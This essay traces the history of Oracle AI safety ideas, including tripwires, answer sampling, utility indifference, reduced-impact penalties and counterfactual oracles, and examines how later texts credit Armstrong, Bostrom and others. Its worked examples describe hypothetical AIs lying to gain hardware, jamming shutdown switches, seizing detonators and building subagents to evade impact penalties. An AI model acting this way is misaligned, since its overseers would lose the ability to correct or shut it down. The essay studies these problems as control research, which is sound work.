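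He also considers what happens after the alarm goes off, which may be the most useful part of his discussion. Impatient managers may switch the system straight back on, or make some token change to prevent another alarm. Suppose a tripwire detects 90% of dangerous episodes, but the project responds properly to only half of its alarms. The project then stops 45% of the episodes, and an expensive improvement to 99% detection would raise that only to about 50%. He and his co-authors had already warned in their joint paper that staff may ignore good security rules. Ignoring them is especially tempting with a tripwire because every alarm delays the work.

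### What a thousand clean answers prove

The other check in the Oxford papers is to examine a random sample of the oracle's answers, which Bostrom doesn't discuss until his chapter on oracles. If the sample contained a lie, the oracle would presumably be shut down, as it would be after setting off a tripwire. But a tripwire monitors the machine itself, while this check is applied to its finished answers.

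The sampling formula also shows how much more checking a stricter guarantee would take. Setting the chance of a clean sample of *n* answers equal to 5% gives the largest error rate *q* that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A thousand checks without an error put the error rate below about 0.3%. To lower that limit to one in a million, people would have to verify three million answers, all to questions they could have solved themselves given enough time.

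The sample also covers only the answers it was drawn from. An oracle that has been honest so far may later learn something new, or decide that it is now strong enough to lie. Resetting the oracle to the same state before every session helps a good deal, because its past answers are then a better guide to its future ones, although the questions will still change.

But no sample of this kind measures how bad the errors are. Two oracles might each give one wrong answer in 5,000, with one getting the date of a treaty wrong and the other approving a reactor design that will melt down. Each would have about an 82% chance of passing a test of 1,000 answers without a mistake, and the operators would have no reason to trust one less than the other.

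## Indifference, reduced impact and domesticity

Operators would need to check fewer answers if the oracle had no reason to give bad ones. For motivational control, the 2012 Oracle AI paper therefore considers ways to give an oracle very limited goals. The simplest is to give it rules, but this soon runs into the problem with waste heat and laser beams that Armstrong described in his solo paper.

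Bostrom makes a similar case in the book, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If this means minimizing the probability of harm, the robot will never act on the later laws about obeying orders and protecting itself, because everything it does changes that probability by at least a tiny amount. Human laws are vague too, but judges mostly ignore readings that the lawmakers plainly didn't want, whereas an oracle has no judge to interpret its rules.

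A high discount rate makes the oracle impatient instead. Suppose a reward loses half its value to the oracle with every hour it has to wait, and an honest answer now is worth 1. A plot that pays a million times as much after a day is then worth

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{24}} \approx 0.06$$

and the oracle isn't interested. But if the plot pays 10³⁰ times as much, it is worth pursuing if it takes 99 hours or less. Impatience rules out slow plans but does little against a fast one with an enormous payoff. It also leaves the oracle with no objection to an answer that ruins next year.

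### The compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) starts with a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI will treat the threat as a small extra task and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably leave them alone, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The person could then still destroy the AI.

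Armstrong's method makes the AI indifferent to being blown up without anyone having to understand what it wants. The more obvious method is to give being blown up the same utility as a successful betrayal, but this requires the designers to know how much utility the AI expects from betrayal. Armstrong remarks that if they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity instead.

He ties the explosives to a random event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise. An outcome of 1 sets them off. He then takes a group *E* of possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of *X*, and divides it into *E*₁, where *X* comes out as 1, and *E*₀, where it comes out as 0. Let *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) be the average utilities the AI expects in each. The AI's new utility function *v* is the same as its old one, *u*, except in worlds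 where *X* = 1, where

$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The last two terms are the compensation. They take away what the AI expected to get if *X* came out as 1, and replace it with what it would have expected if *X* had come out as 0. Its expected utility is now

$$p\,U(E_0) + (1-p)\,U(E_0) = U(E_0)$$

whatever *p* is, so it gains nothing by changing the odds.

The paperclip factory from the earlier example makes 1,000 clips in a full year, or 500 if the operators switch it off halfway, which they will try to do with probability 0.2. In this version, their switch triggers a quantum event that stops the factory 99% of the time. Without compensation, a press of the switch leaves the machine with an average of 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 505 clips. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 505 = 901, and jamming it is worth 990, so the machine jams it. With compensation, a stopped factory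 scores 500 − 500 + 1,000 = 1,000. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1,000 to the machine and jamming it is still worth 990, so it leaves the switch alone. The compensation exists only in the machine's scoring, so nobody has to supply the missing 500 clips.

Armstrong prefers a quantum event because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out beforehand that *X* was certain to be 1, it would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

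The report's reference list includes the joint paper as an upcoming work called "Oracle AI", with Armstrong, Bostrom, Toby Ord and Sandberg in alphabetical order. By 2012 Ord was no longer listed as an author, and Sandberg came before Bostrom. The published order therefore probably reflects a later decision about who had contributed what, and Ord may have contributed more than the credit for suggesting resets implies.

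### Backups and lottery tickets

Readers on LessWrong looked for cases where the method in Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* fails. One numerical example shows why he compares only worlds with the same history. Suppose an AI doesn't mind being destroyed if it has a backup but minds a great deal if it has none, and it doesn't yet know which is the case and thinks both equally likely. The worlds where *X* = 1 have an average utility of 1 and the others have an average of 2, so a single correction for all the worlds where *X* = 1 adds 1 to each.

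| | Utility if it survives (*X* = 0) | Utility if destroyed (*X* = 1) | Destroyed, after one correction for all worlds | Destroyed, after a separate correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No backup | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

After the single correction, the AI is indifferent on average. But if it learns that it has no backup, surviving is worth 2 and being destroyed only 1, so it gains by interfering with the explosives. A separate correction for each history fixes this. The 2010 report also proves that an AI can start with a crude correction and refine it as it learns to distinguish more histories, while keeping the earlier averages correct. This gives the operators a rough test, since the two averages should match even in a simplified utility function that humans can follow.

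Another reader thought that an indifferent AI would buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to dying if it lost. The reader reasoned that the AI would survive only if it won, so surviving would be worth as much as winning, and the compensation would make dying worth the same. Armstrong answered that the AI has already lost the lottery when the detonator fires, so the compensation is based on the difference between dying and surviving after a loss, and doesn't include the value of the jackpot. The reader withdrew the objection, mostly blaming a careless reading of the text around the formulas.

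### An oracle that expects no readers

The 2012 Oracle AI paper applies the same method to an oracle's answers, so that the oracle doesn't care whether anybody reads them. In the LessWrong comments, Armstrong describes passing each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone sees it. The designers then make the oracle indifferent between its answer being read and being erased. One reader worked out that an AI treated this way behaves as if *X* were certain to come out as 0, the outcome that gets no compensation, and Armstrong agreed. In the oracle's case 0 stands for erasure, so the oracle chooses its answer as if it were certain to be erased.

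Suppose an oracle values an accurate answer at 1 and extra computing hardware at 10. A flattering lie would give it a 50% chance of getting the hardware from its operators, and the truth a 10% chance. If the operators read the answer, the lie is worth 5 and the truth is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the oracle lies. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, it can't help the oracle get hardware, so the lie is worth 0 and the truth 1. An indifferent oracle chooses as if its answer will be erased, so it tells the truth.

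The reader suggested a simpler way to get this behaviour, by making the AI certain that *X* would be 0. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities. An oracle certain that its answer would be erased would later discover that people had read it, and he thought it unhealthy for an AI to learn that something it had thought impossible had happened. It might also deduce that humans had tampered with its beliefs, and why.

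In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke developed this into what they called a counterfactual oracle. It is scored only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it has to predict what will happen if it is ignored. This solves the problem in the bank run example, where forecasts of 5% and 90% could each be self-fulfilling. The chance of a run if nobody hears the forecast is a single number, say 10%, and the oracle has no incentive to report anything else. But 10% may be wrong once the public hears it. The design also suits forecasts better than inventions, because an unread forecast can be checked by waiting to see what happens, while somebody or something has to test a battery design.

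### Where indifference fails

Indifference removes only one of the AI's motives. The reader who had compared it to a change of belief thought that the AI with the explosives would still try not to alarm the person watching it, because that person might phone the power plant or have another button. The AI would seem cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure it knew of, and by then it would matter little that it ignored one set of explosives. Armstrong conceded most of this but hoped that the AI might at least disable the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

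An indifferent machine also has no reason to avoid being shut down. In *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, another LessWrong discussion, a paperclip maximiser compares a plan that makes 1,000 clips before its operators shut it down with one that makes 999 and leaves it running to make more. If the machine counts shutdown as no loss, it prefers the first plan for one extra clip. That is safe for the operators, but they would have to keep replacing the machine.

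The method also needs a utility function that somebody can find and adjust. A LessWrong reader doubted that an AI would have one as a separate piece of code. Armstrong replied that people need access to the function to adjust it but don't have to understand it. That helps if the designers wrote the function, but if a machine's preferences come from training and are spread through a neural network, there may be nothing to adjust.

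Armstrong was most worried about self-improvement. He expected an indifferent AI to stay indifferent as it rewrote itself, unless it had a special reason not to, such as a rival threatening to blow up every AI of that kind. But he warned that this was not guaranteed. The AI might also follow the correction literally while defeating its purpose, for example by making betrayal more valuable in worlds where *X* never happens.

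Armstrong returned to utility indifference several times. He posted another version to LessWrong in *Trapping AIs via utility indifference* (Armstrong 2012), and gwern, a regular there, recalled that the forum had already criticised the idea heavily. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) adapted it to machines that are still learning their values from people and might manipulate their teachers into giving them values that are easier to satisfy.

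The most recent related proposal, Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), tries to do without the adjustment by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent may prefer one full year to another, but has no preference between a full year and half of one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose jamming the factory's switch means making ten fewer clips however long the machine runs. The agent then gains nothing by jamming it, because the only benefit would be a better chance of a full year, which the agent ignores. Thornley hopes to train an agent that never has the preference for survival that Armstrong would correct after the fact. The proof doesn't show whether training can reliably do this, which is an empirical question.

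### A world without the machine

An oracle's answers affect the world even if the oracle ignores those effects. For example, it may truthfully describe a cheap explosive simply because somebody asked. In his work on reduced impact, Armstrong tries to limit the effects themselves by giving the machine an incentive to leave the world much as it would otherwise have been.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong 2012) was an appeal for help on LessWrong, and the earliest post that links to it dates from 28 February 2012. Armstrong begins by observing that if you play chess against Deep Blue, you can't predict its moves, but you know that you will lose, because you know its goal. A superintelligence's goal is likewise the most important fact about the future. So if a machine has little impact, its goal shouldn't matter much, and a world without the machine should look much like the world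 with it.

To make the comparison precise, he imagines a "master" AI that can only write the program *S* for a "disciple" AI, which will act in the world. The program travels down a wire, where a random event usually lets it through (*X* = 1) but occasionally erases it (*X* = 0). The world without the machine is the world in which *X* = 0. He takes this device from his work on indifference, where it served a different purpose.

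The master maximises its utility minus a penalty for the difference between the two futures. Comparing them world by world doesn't work. Every exact world either contains a busy disciple or doesn't, so the two futures have almost no worlds in common and every disciple gets the maximum penalty. Armstrong therefore groups similar worlds into categories *W*. With *e* standing for everything the master has observed, one version of the penalty is

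$$R(S) = \sum_W \big|\,P(W \mid e, S, X{=}1) - P(W \mid e, S, X{=}0)\,\big|$$

Suppose the world economy can be either normal or abnormal, and has a 99% chance of being normal without the disciple. The master wants a thousand paperclips and gets no benefit from more, so its utility runs from 0 to 1. A modest disciple has a 95% chance of making the clips and lowers the chance of a normal economy to 98.9%. Its penalty is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, and its score is 0.948. A disciple that takes over the world is certain to make the clips and wreck the economy. Its penalty is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and its score is −0.98. Doing nothing scores 0, so the master builds the modest disciple. The cap on utility is essential, because a master that wanted as many clips as possible could accept any penalty of this size.

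A finite penalty also avoids the problem in Yudkowsky's 2008 example, where infinite penalties made every action equally bad.

### Choosing what to measure

The result depends on how the categories are drawn. Armstrong suggests a huge number of measurements, including national income, the volume of sewage in every city, the price of circus tickets and the number of cat pictures people look at each minute. He compares this to the joint paper, which tried to define a limited effect on humanity using human survival as a proxy. The newer version is stricter, because a machine that ruled everybody but kept them alive would do well on a measure of survival but would probably change the price of circus tickets.

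Armstrong admits that the disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping all the numbers steady, or while keeping only the instrument readings steady. He hopes that with enough varied measurements, the master will decide that a few paperclips aren't worth the risk.

He also looks for a measure that doesn't need a list. One option is to check only whether the two futures are uncertain in the same way, with the same spread and number of peaks, whatever the worlds contain. The most interesting option is to compare how much different facts matter. In an ordinary year, the name of the next American president matters more than the fact that some extremely complicated pattern of light and sound could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, the second fact matters more. A master that has to keep the importance of such facts unchanged would find it very hard to plan a takeover,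 because it could use only facts that were going to matter anyway. Armstrong acknowledged that he had no formula for importance.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

In the sharpest objection in the comments, a reader argued that the penalty would make the machine more active. As with the spinning disk in Yudkowsky's 2008 post, anything the machine does will eventually change the weather. To cancel its own effects, it might spread tiny machines across the planet and force events back onto the path they would have taken without it. In the reader's example, an oracle answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Seeing the word makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

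Another reader replied that the penalty compares the machine's expectations rather than actual outcomes, a distinction Armstrong's post had also made. If the oracle can't tell which way a sneeze will push the weather, it might put the chance of a Florida hurricane at 10% whether it answers or not. The difference is then zero, even though the actual weather will be different. The machine can also always do nothing, so it would not choose a disruptive clean-up if the penalty outweighed any benefit.

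With this reply, the idea works for machines that are as bad as we are at forecasting chaos, and Armstrong explicitly assumes that an AI can't unravel chaos and track every particle. But a machine that forecasts better can foresee more of its side effects, so it has more to clean up. The reply also describes what a good measure must do without showing that one exists. The reader who defended it gave an easy case, where the measure covers only the world outside a well-insulated box for the next hour. He then conceded that a good physical box would do much the same, and doubted that Armstrong could find the more general notion he wanted.

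### Domesticity in the book

Bostrom spends about a page of *Superintelligence* on this approach, which he calls domesticity. He thinks narrow goals might be easier to specify than good behaviour in general, because a full set of values has to settle every trade-off in every situation. His example is an oracle that aims to answer correctly and to have as little impact as possible, apart from the incidental effects of accurate, non-manipulative answers.

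The master's penalty has no such exception and counts every difference the disciple makes. The exception makes the oracle more useful, since a cure for malaria is meant to change the world. But it also relies heavily on the definition of "non-manipulative", because an oracle could cause almost any change through its answers if that definition had a gap.

Bostrom warns that a bad measure of impact would lead to bad trade-offs, so the measure has to match our own sense of what counts as a large or small effect. Armstrong had spent most of his 2012 post on this problem. The book's page on the idea covers the aim and the main difficulty, but omits Armstrong's imagined world without the machine, his penalty formula and his hurricane example.

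It is unclear who first called such a system domestic. The earliest dated use found for this history is Armstrong's LessWrong post "Domesticating reduced impact AIs", published on 14 February 2013, more than a year before the book came out. But Bostrom's manuscript had been circulating since January 2011, and Armstrong could have coined the word himself or heard it from Bostrom, his colleague. The origin of the method is clearer. By early 2012 Armstrong had published the comparison with a world where the machine never ran, which he called reduced impact. The book, two years later, gives only a short general description of the same aim.

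### Aiming the laser

A machine that changes nothing is useless, so Armstrong next looked for a way to get large benefits from machines that are each designed to have a small effect. In *Reduced impact AI*, a post of November 2013, a comet is heading for Earth and the world's governments have built a giant laser on the moon to vaporise it. In *High impact from low impact*, from April 2015, the target is an asteroid and two AIs help aim the laser, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI assumes that the other's signal will be scrambled. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate would have almost no impact, and each AI gives it. Because neither signal is actually scrambled, the laser hits the asteroid.

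Armstrong pointed out a flaw in the scheme. One of the AIs could build a second machine, a subagent, that behaves perfectly if the other signal is scrambled and does something terrible if it isn't. The penalty applies only to the AI's impact in the imagined case where the signal is scrambled, and that impact would still be small. The AI would therefore not be penalized for the harm the subagent does in reality, where the signal isn't scrambled.

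Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) turned the posts into a paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, whose title page is dated 2015. They present low impact as an alternative to searching for safe goals, since it should stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal is simple or dangerous. Armstrong (2017) announced the paper to the alignment community in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, describing it as a write-up of the earlier ideas. In the only comment there, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that people with a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid could put the problem to a safe mathematics oracle and wouldn't need the scheme. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, she argued, the "correct" coordinate might hit the asteroid through some unintended influence on the world. On her account, using the two AIs is both necessary and safe for only a fairly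 narrow range of problems.

Later researchers on impact measures came to doubt that any measure could be neutral about values. Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects in AI, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a measure probably couldn't be both neutral and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water. A robot that knocks over a bucket may spill some rainwater or the only drinking water for miles, and the physical change is much the same in both cases. To penalize the second more heavily, the measure has to include something about what people need the water for. Armstrong had hoped to leave out that kind of knowledge when he argued that a safe oracle was simpler than a safe free agent. A designer might still need much less than a full account of human values, since knowing that people need to drink is far simpler than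 knowing what would make a good society.

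## Whom later readers credit

Researchers who work on impact measures probably know Armstrong's name, but someone who reads about oracles and tripwires in a review of *Superintelligence* may never see it. Fourteen texts written since the book give a rough idea of who gets the credit: six academic papers, three reviews of the book, three wiki entries, one press article and one long essay on AI policy. None of them credits Armstrong alone. Six name only Bostrom, four name him together with Armstrong and Sandberg, three name nobody, and one gives Yudkowsky nearly all the credit.

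These counts don't measure the literature as a whole. The texts came from web searches for the ideas and for reviews of the book, which favour free English-language texts and people close to AI safety, and none is a popular book. The counts also include only names given in the passage where an idea comes up, so a text counted as naming nobody may name somebody elsewhere. Even if the fourteen texts were a random sample, the true share crediting Bostrom alone could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%.

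### Credit for the scheme

Bostrom deserves the credit for the classification as the book sets it out. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, lists the genie and the sovereign under his name and the book's title. That reference is correct, but the project's genie fulfils every wish "to the letter", while Bostrom wanted one that follows the spirit of a command. The same list includes a "Seed AI" that works on its own design, which Yudkowsky wrote about in 2001. Evidently an idea can be credited to Bostrom just because his book discusses it.

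*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) includes a table of eight control methods, four under capability control and four under motivation selection, captioned "Taxonomy of superintelligence control methods proposed by Bostrom". Bostrom proposed the taxonomy but not all of the methods, since one of the table's examples is Asimov's laws of robotics. A newcomer could easily read the caption as crediting him with the methods too, because the paper doesn't cite Armstrong.

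The table is only background to the paper's own argument, a proof that no program can decide, for every program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. If such a checker existed, we could apply it to a new program that runs any program *T* on input *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when *T* finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. Because the proof is so general, the paper needed only one recent summary of the control methods, and the proof didn't depend on which of them had come from Armstrong.

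### The word and the analysis

LessWrong's wiki entry on oracle AI divides the credit more carefully than any other source in the sample. It credits Bostrom with the name, and the 2008 comment supports this. It credits Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom with the detailed discussion of safety in their 2012 Oracle AI paper, and Yudkowsky with the argument that every oracle will have goals of its own.

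The entry went through several drafts. In the edit history at LessWrong, an early version lists utility indifference among the joint paper's subjects. A later rewrite replaced the list and dropped the mention, although Armstrong had first published the idea alone. The rewriting also made the entry more accurate. An earlier version said the paper concluded that oracles are safer than free agents, and a later one says they are "probably" safer. One of the editors, Kaj Sotala, co-wrote the 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, so he knew the older papers well.

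### Methods with a missing author

Crediting Bostrom alone is less satisfactory for methods that Armstrong had already published as lead author, such as checking a random sample of answers or comparing several oracles. The earliest example is *Book review*, posted on the blog Bayesian Investor in July 2014. The reviewer says that Bostrom "catalogs" more ways of controlling an AI than the reviewer had considered, including tripwires, oracles and genies. "Catalogs" is a fair verb because it doesn't imply that Bostrom invented them, but the reviewer doesn't say who did.

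The reviewer also asks why we should worry more about an oracle's operator misusing it than about the designers of other types of AI giving them selfish goals. That question is one for Bostrom, because the emphasis on misuse was his. The reviewer's other question is why people who can't check an oracle's proposal for a safe AI should expect to do better by writing their own. That question applies to anyone who doubts oracles, and Yudkowsky's readers could have asked him it in 2008.

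Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes Bostrom as exploring "oracle" AIs and finding that most intuitively appealing approaches to safety are surprisingly dangerous. Brundage doesn't mention the joint paper, which had reached a similar conclusion about most of its own methods. Armstrong appears only as "Bostrom's colleague", in a newspaper quotation about an AI that keeps people safe and happy by entombing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Brundage describes the earlier writing on long-term AI risk as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. This description leaves out journal articles, including the joint paper and Bostrom's own "The Superintelligent Will".

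Brundage did credit other people for their ideas when he knew the source. He notes, for instance, that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in arguing that a village idiot is closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a similar gap. Its entry on AI boxing recommends three pages of Bostrom's book and nothing else, though Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Yampolskiy and the Oxford group had all written about confinement before the book came out. The 2015 Hot Air article is the sixth text to name only Bostrom, but it reported his own remarks, so there was little reason to name anyone else.

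### The case for Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that Bostrom had received credit that belonged to Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) writes that all the "Big Ideas" in Bostrom's book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's work. Goertzel had co-organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012 and knew most of the book's themes from Bostrom's papers and conversations with him. He compares the book with Chalmers's 2010 paper, which gave careful philosophical form to arguments that the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had made more casually.

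Goertzel's claim is much stronger for the general argument that superintelligence is dangerous than for the ninth and tenth chapters. Yudkowsky's best-known contribution on oracles was an argument against relying on them. He didn't work out how many answers to check or how to reset the machine between questions. Goertzel admits that he is oversimplifying and that Bostrom contributed many detailed ideas. Most of the control methods are details of this kind, and some are Armstrong's.

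### When the history starts in 2012

Specialists who write about oracles usually name Armstrong and Sandberg but tend not to mention older work. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) look for existing software that resembles an oracle and settle on computer algebra systems, which solve equations and manipulate formulas. They propose connecting these systems to theorem provers, which check every step of a proof, so that errors in the algebra would be harder for a larger AI to exploit.

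Some later readers quote the joint paper's warning that an oracle could "offer us the world" and attribute it to "Armstrong, Bostrom, and Sandberg". The attribution is correct, though Armstrong also used the material in his solo paper. These readers list much the same control methods as the joint paper, including physical security, narrow answers, virtual worlds and resets. They also keep its term "epistemic capability control" for restricting what the oracle can communicate. Someone who had learned the subject only from Bostrom's book would more likely have listed boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

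But their 76 references do not include Yudkowsky's 2008 post, though they cite other work of his. They also omit Yampolskiy's article on confinement, although he was a guest editor of the journal issue they wrote for and they thank him in the acknowledgements. For Oracle AI itself, they cite the book, the joint paper and later work by Armstrong. They also cite a paper on "reflective oracles", a mathematical device for agents that reason about one another, which has little in common with Oracle AI except the word "oracle".

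Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues start the history at the same point. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They write that an AI that only answers questions is "not a new idea", and cite the joint paper, the book and the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke on counterfactual oracles. The earliest of these appeared four years after Yudkowsky wrote about people reinventing the oracle.

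They also cite only the joint paper for the worry that agent-like behaviour might emerge unexpectedly. This gives Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, as its co-authors, too much credit, because Yudkowsky had raised the worry in 2008 and Bostrom discusses it most fully in the book's pages on tools.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) cites both the joint paper and the book. It also cites the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which does not credit Armstrong.

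### Ideas without an author

Later texts sometimes differ on whom they credit for the same point. An oracle affects the world through its answers, so it can be regarded as an agent even if it does nothing else. Bengio and colleagues credit this to Armstrong and O'Rorke. The LessWrong entry credits Yudkowsky with a similar conclusion, although his reason was that finding the answers takes goal-directed work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the point to language models that answer questions, without naming anyone.

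That last paper does cite a source for "Scientist AI", but probably the wrong one. The source is a 2024 work by Lu and colleagues, almost certainly *The AI Scientist*, which describes a system that carries out research by itself. Bengio's proposal is close to the opposite, since it keeps the machine from acting on its own. If a similar title can lead to the wrong person being credited for an idea barely a year old, some confusion about an idea from before 2008 is unsurprising.

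*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against building general superintelligence and recommends passive "oracles" and "Tool AI" instead. It doesn't mention Bostrom or Armstrong where it recommends oracles, or Karnofsky where it introduces Tool AI. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation," in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing anyone for it.

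The EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines these methods as restricting what an AI can do, then lists boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Incentives don't fit that definition. They are on the list because Bostrom included them in his, so the mismatch shows that the list came from him even though the sentence doesn't name him.

### Credit follows the subject

| Text | Date | Mainly about | Credited |
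|---|---|---|---|
| *Book review* | 2014 | The book | Bostrom |
| Hot Air | 2015 | Bostrom's views | Bostrom |
| Brundage | 2015 | The book | Bostrom |
| Goertzel | 2015 | The book | Yudkowsky |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | 2016 | Whether control is possible | Bostrom |
| Sarma and Hay | 2017 | Oracles | All three authors |
| *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* | 2017 | Oracles | All three authors |
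| *Keep the Future Human* | 2023 | AI policy | Nobody |
| LessWrong, oracle entry | 2024 version | Oracles | Bostrom for the name, all three authors for the analysis |
| *SciFi-Benchmark* | 2025 | Robot behaviour | Bostrom |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | 2025 | AI without goals | All three authors |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 2026 | The path to superintelligence | Nobody |
| EA Forum, boxing entry | Undated | Boxing | Bostrom |
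| EA Forum, capability control entry | Undated | Capability control | Nobody |

Only four of the fourteen texts name all three authors. These are also the four that deal closely with question-answering machines, and all of them cite or mention the joint paper. One is Armstrong's own, so only three are independent. The other ten discuss the book, use its scheme or mention the ideas in passing, and none credits Armstrong or Sandberg with any of the ideas.

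Four of the five texts from 2014 to 2016 name only Bostrom, compared with one of the seven from 2017 on. But most of the early texts are about the book or its author, so the difference could again be due to subject rather than date.

Sandberg gets the least credit of the three. Later writers never credit him separately, and they name him only when they list all the authors. Citations shortened to "Armstrong et al." omit both his name and Bostrom's.

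### Counting citations

In May 2026, the joint paper had 64 citations in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications and the citations between them. That is fewer than five a year, a modest number for a paper that specialists treat as the standard reference.

A comparison with the book needs a citation count from the same database in the same month. A Google Scholar count for the book would exaggerate the difference, because Google Scholar searches a much wider range of documents than Crossref. Even two Crossref counts would need careful reading, because the joint paper has only one subject, while people cite *Superintelligence* for its survey of expert opinion, the speed of an intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis and much else. Most of the book's citations may have nothing to do with oracles or control methods.

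### Why the credit went to one name

The book reached far more people than the papers did. Brundage mentions enthusiastic recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and a $10 million donation by Musk for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million would go toward a centre led by Bostrom. Grace led a weekly discussion of the book on LessWrong, following a reading guide written by MIRI. The group discussed capability control in *Superintelligence 13* and the castes in *Superintelligence 15*, both in December 2014, and was still going in late March 2015, according to the posts listed on GreaterWrong's *reading group* page. So even on the forum where Armstrong had posted early versions of his work, people were studying these subjects in Bostrom's book.

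The book's reach is a weaker explanation for the EA Forum's entry on boxing, because its editors were well placed to know the older papers. They may have preferred the most convenient summary. *Book review* calls the book "substantially better organized" than earlier thoughtful writing on the subject, and a reader who wants one reference for everything will naturally choose it. Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, submitted their survey before the book came out and had no summary on that scale to cite. Their bibliography instead lists Armstrong's "Chaining God", his report on utility indifference and the joint paper.

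Goertzel notes that Yudkowsky published in mailing lists, blog posts and online essays, which academics might hesitate to cite. The reference lists don't support this very well, since Brundage cites posts on both LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and Sarma and Hay cite a blog post by the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. But the posts they cited were recent or by somebody well known. An old post with the argument scattered through its comments is much harder to find, and that may matter more than its low standing. Neither problem explains the neglect of the joint paper, which came out in the same journal and the same year as "The Superintelligent Will".

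Bostrom's position may also have helped. Merton also described a "Matthew effect", in which famous scientists get more than their share of the credit for joint or similar work. *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, introduces Bostrom as an Oxford professor and the founding director of FHI, with more than 200 publications. But the interviewer gives the book's "lucid prose" and thought experiments as the reason for seeking him out, and Goertzel also praises the writing. Readers who cared mainly about rank could have credited Bostrom with the joint paper too, since he was its best-known author, but the specialists in the sample don't.

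Bostrom was both the director and the author of the bestseller, so it is hard to tell how much each role contributed to the credit he receives. The closest thing to a test is Armstrong's own popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, which also came out in 2014 and covered some of the same topics. Brundage, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Sarma and Hay all cite Bostrom's book but not Armstrong's. However, *Smarter Than Us* was short and came from a small non-profit, while *Superintelligence* had 352 pages and extensive notes and was published by Oxford University Press. Those differences could easily explain the neglect of Armstrong's book, even if he had been the director.
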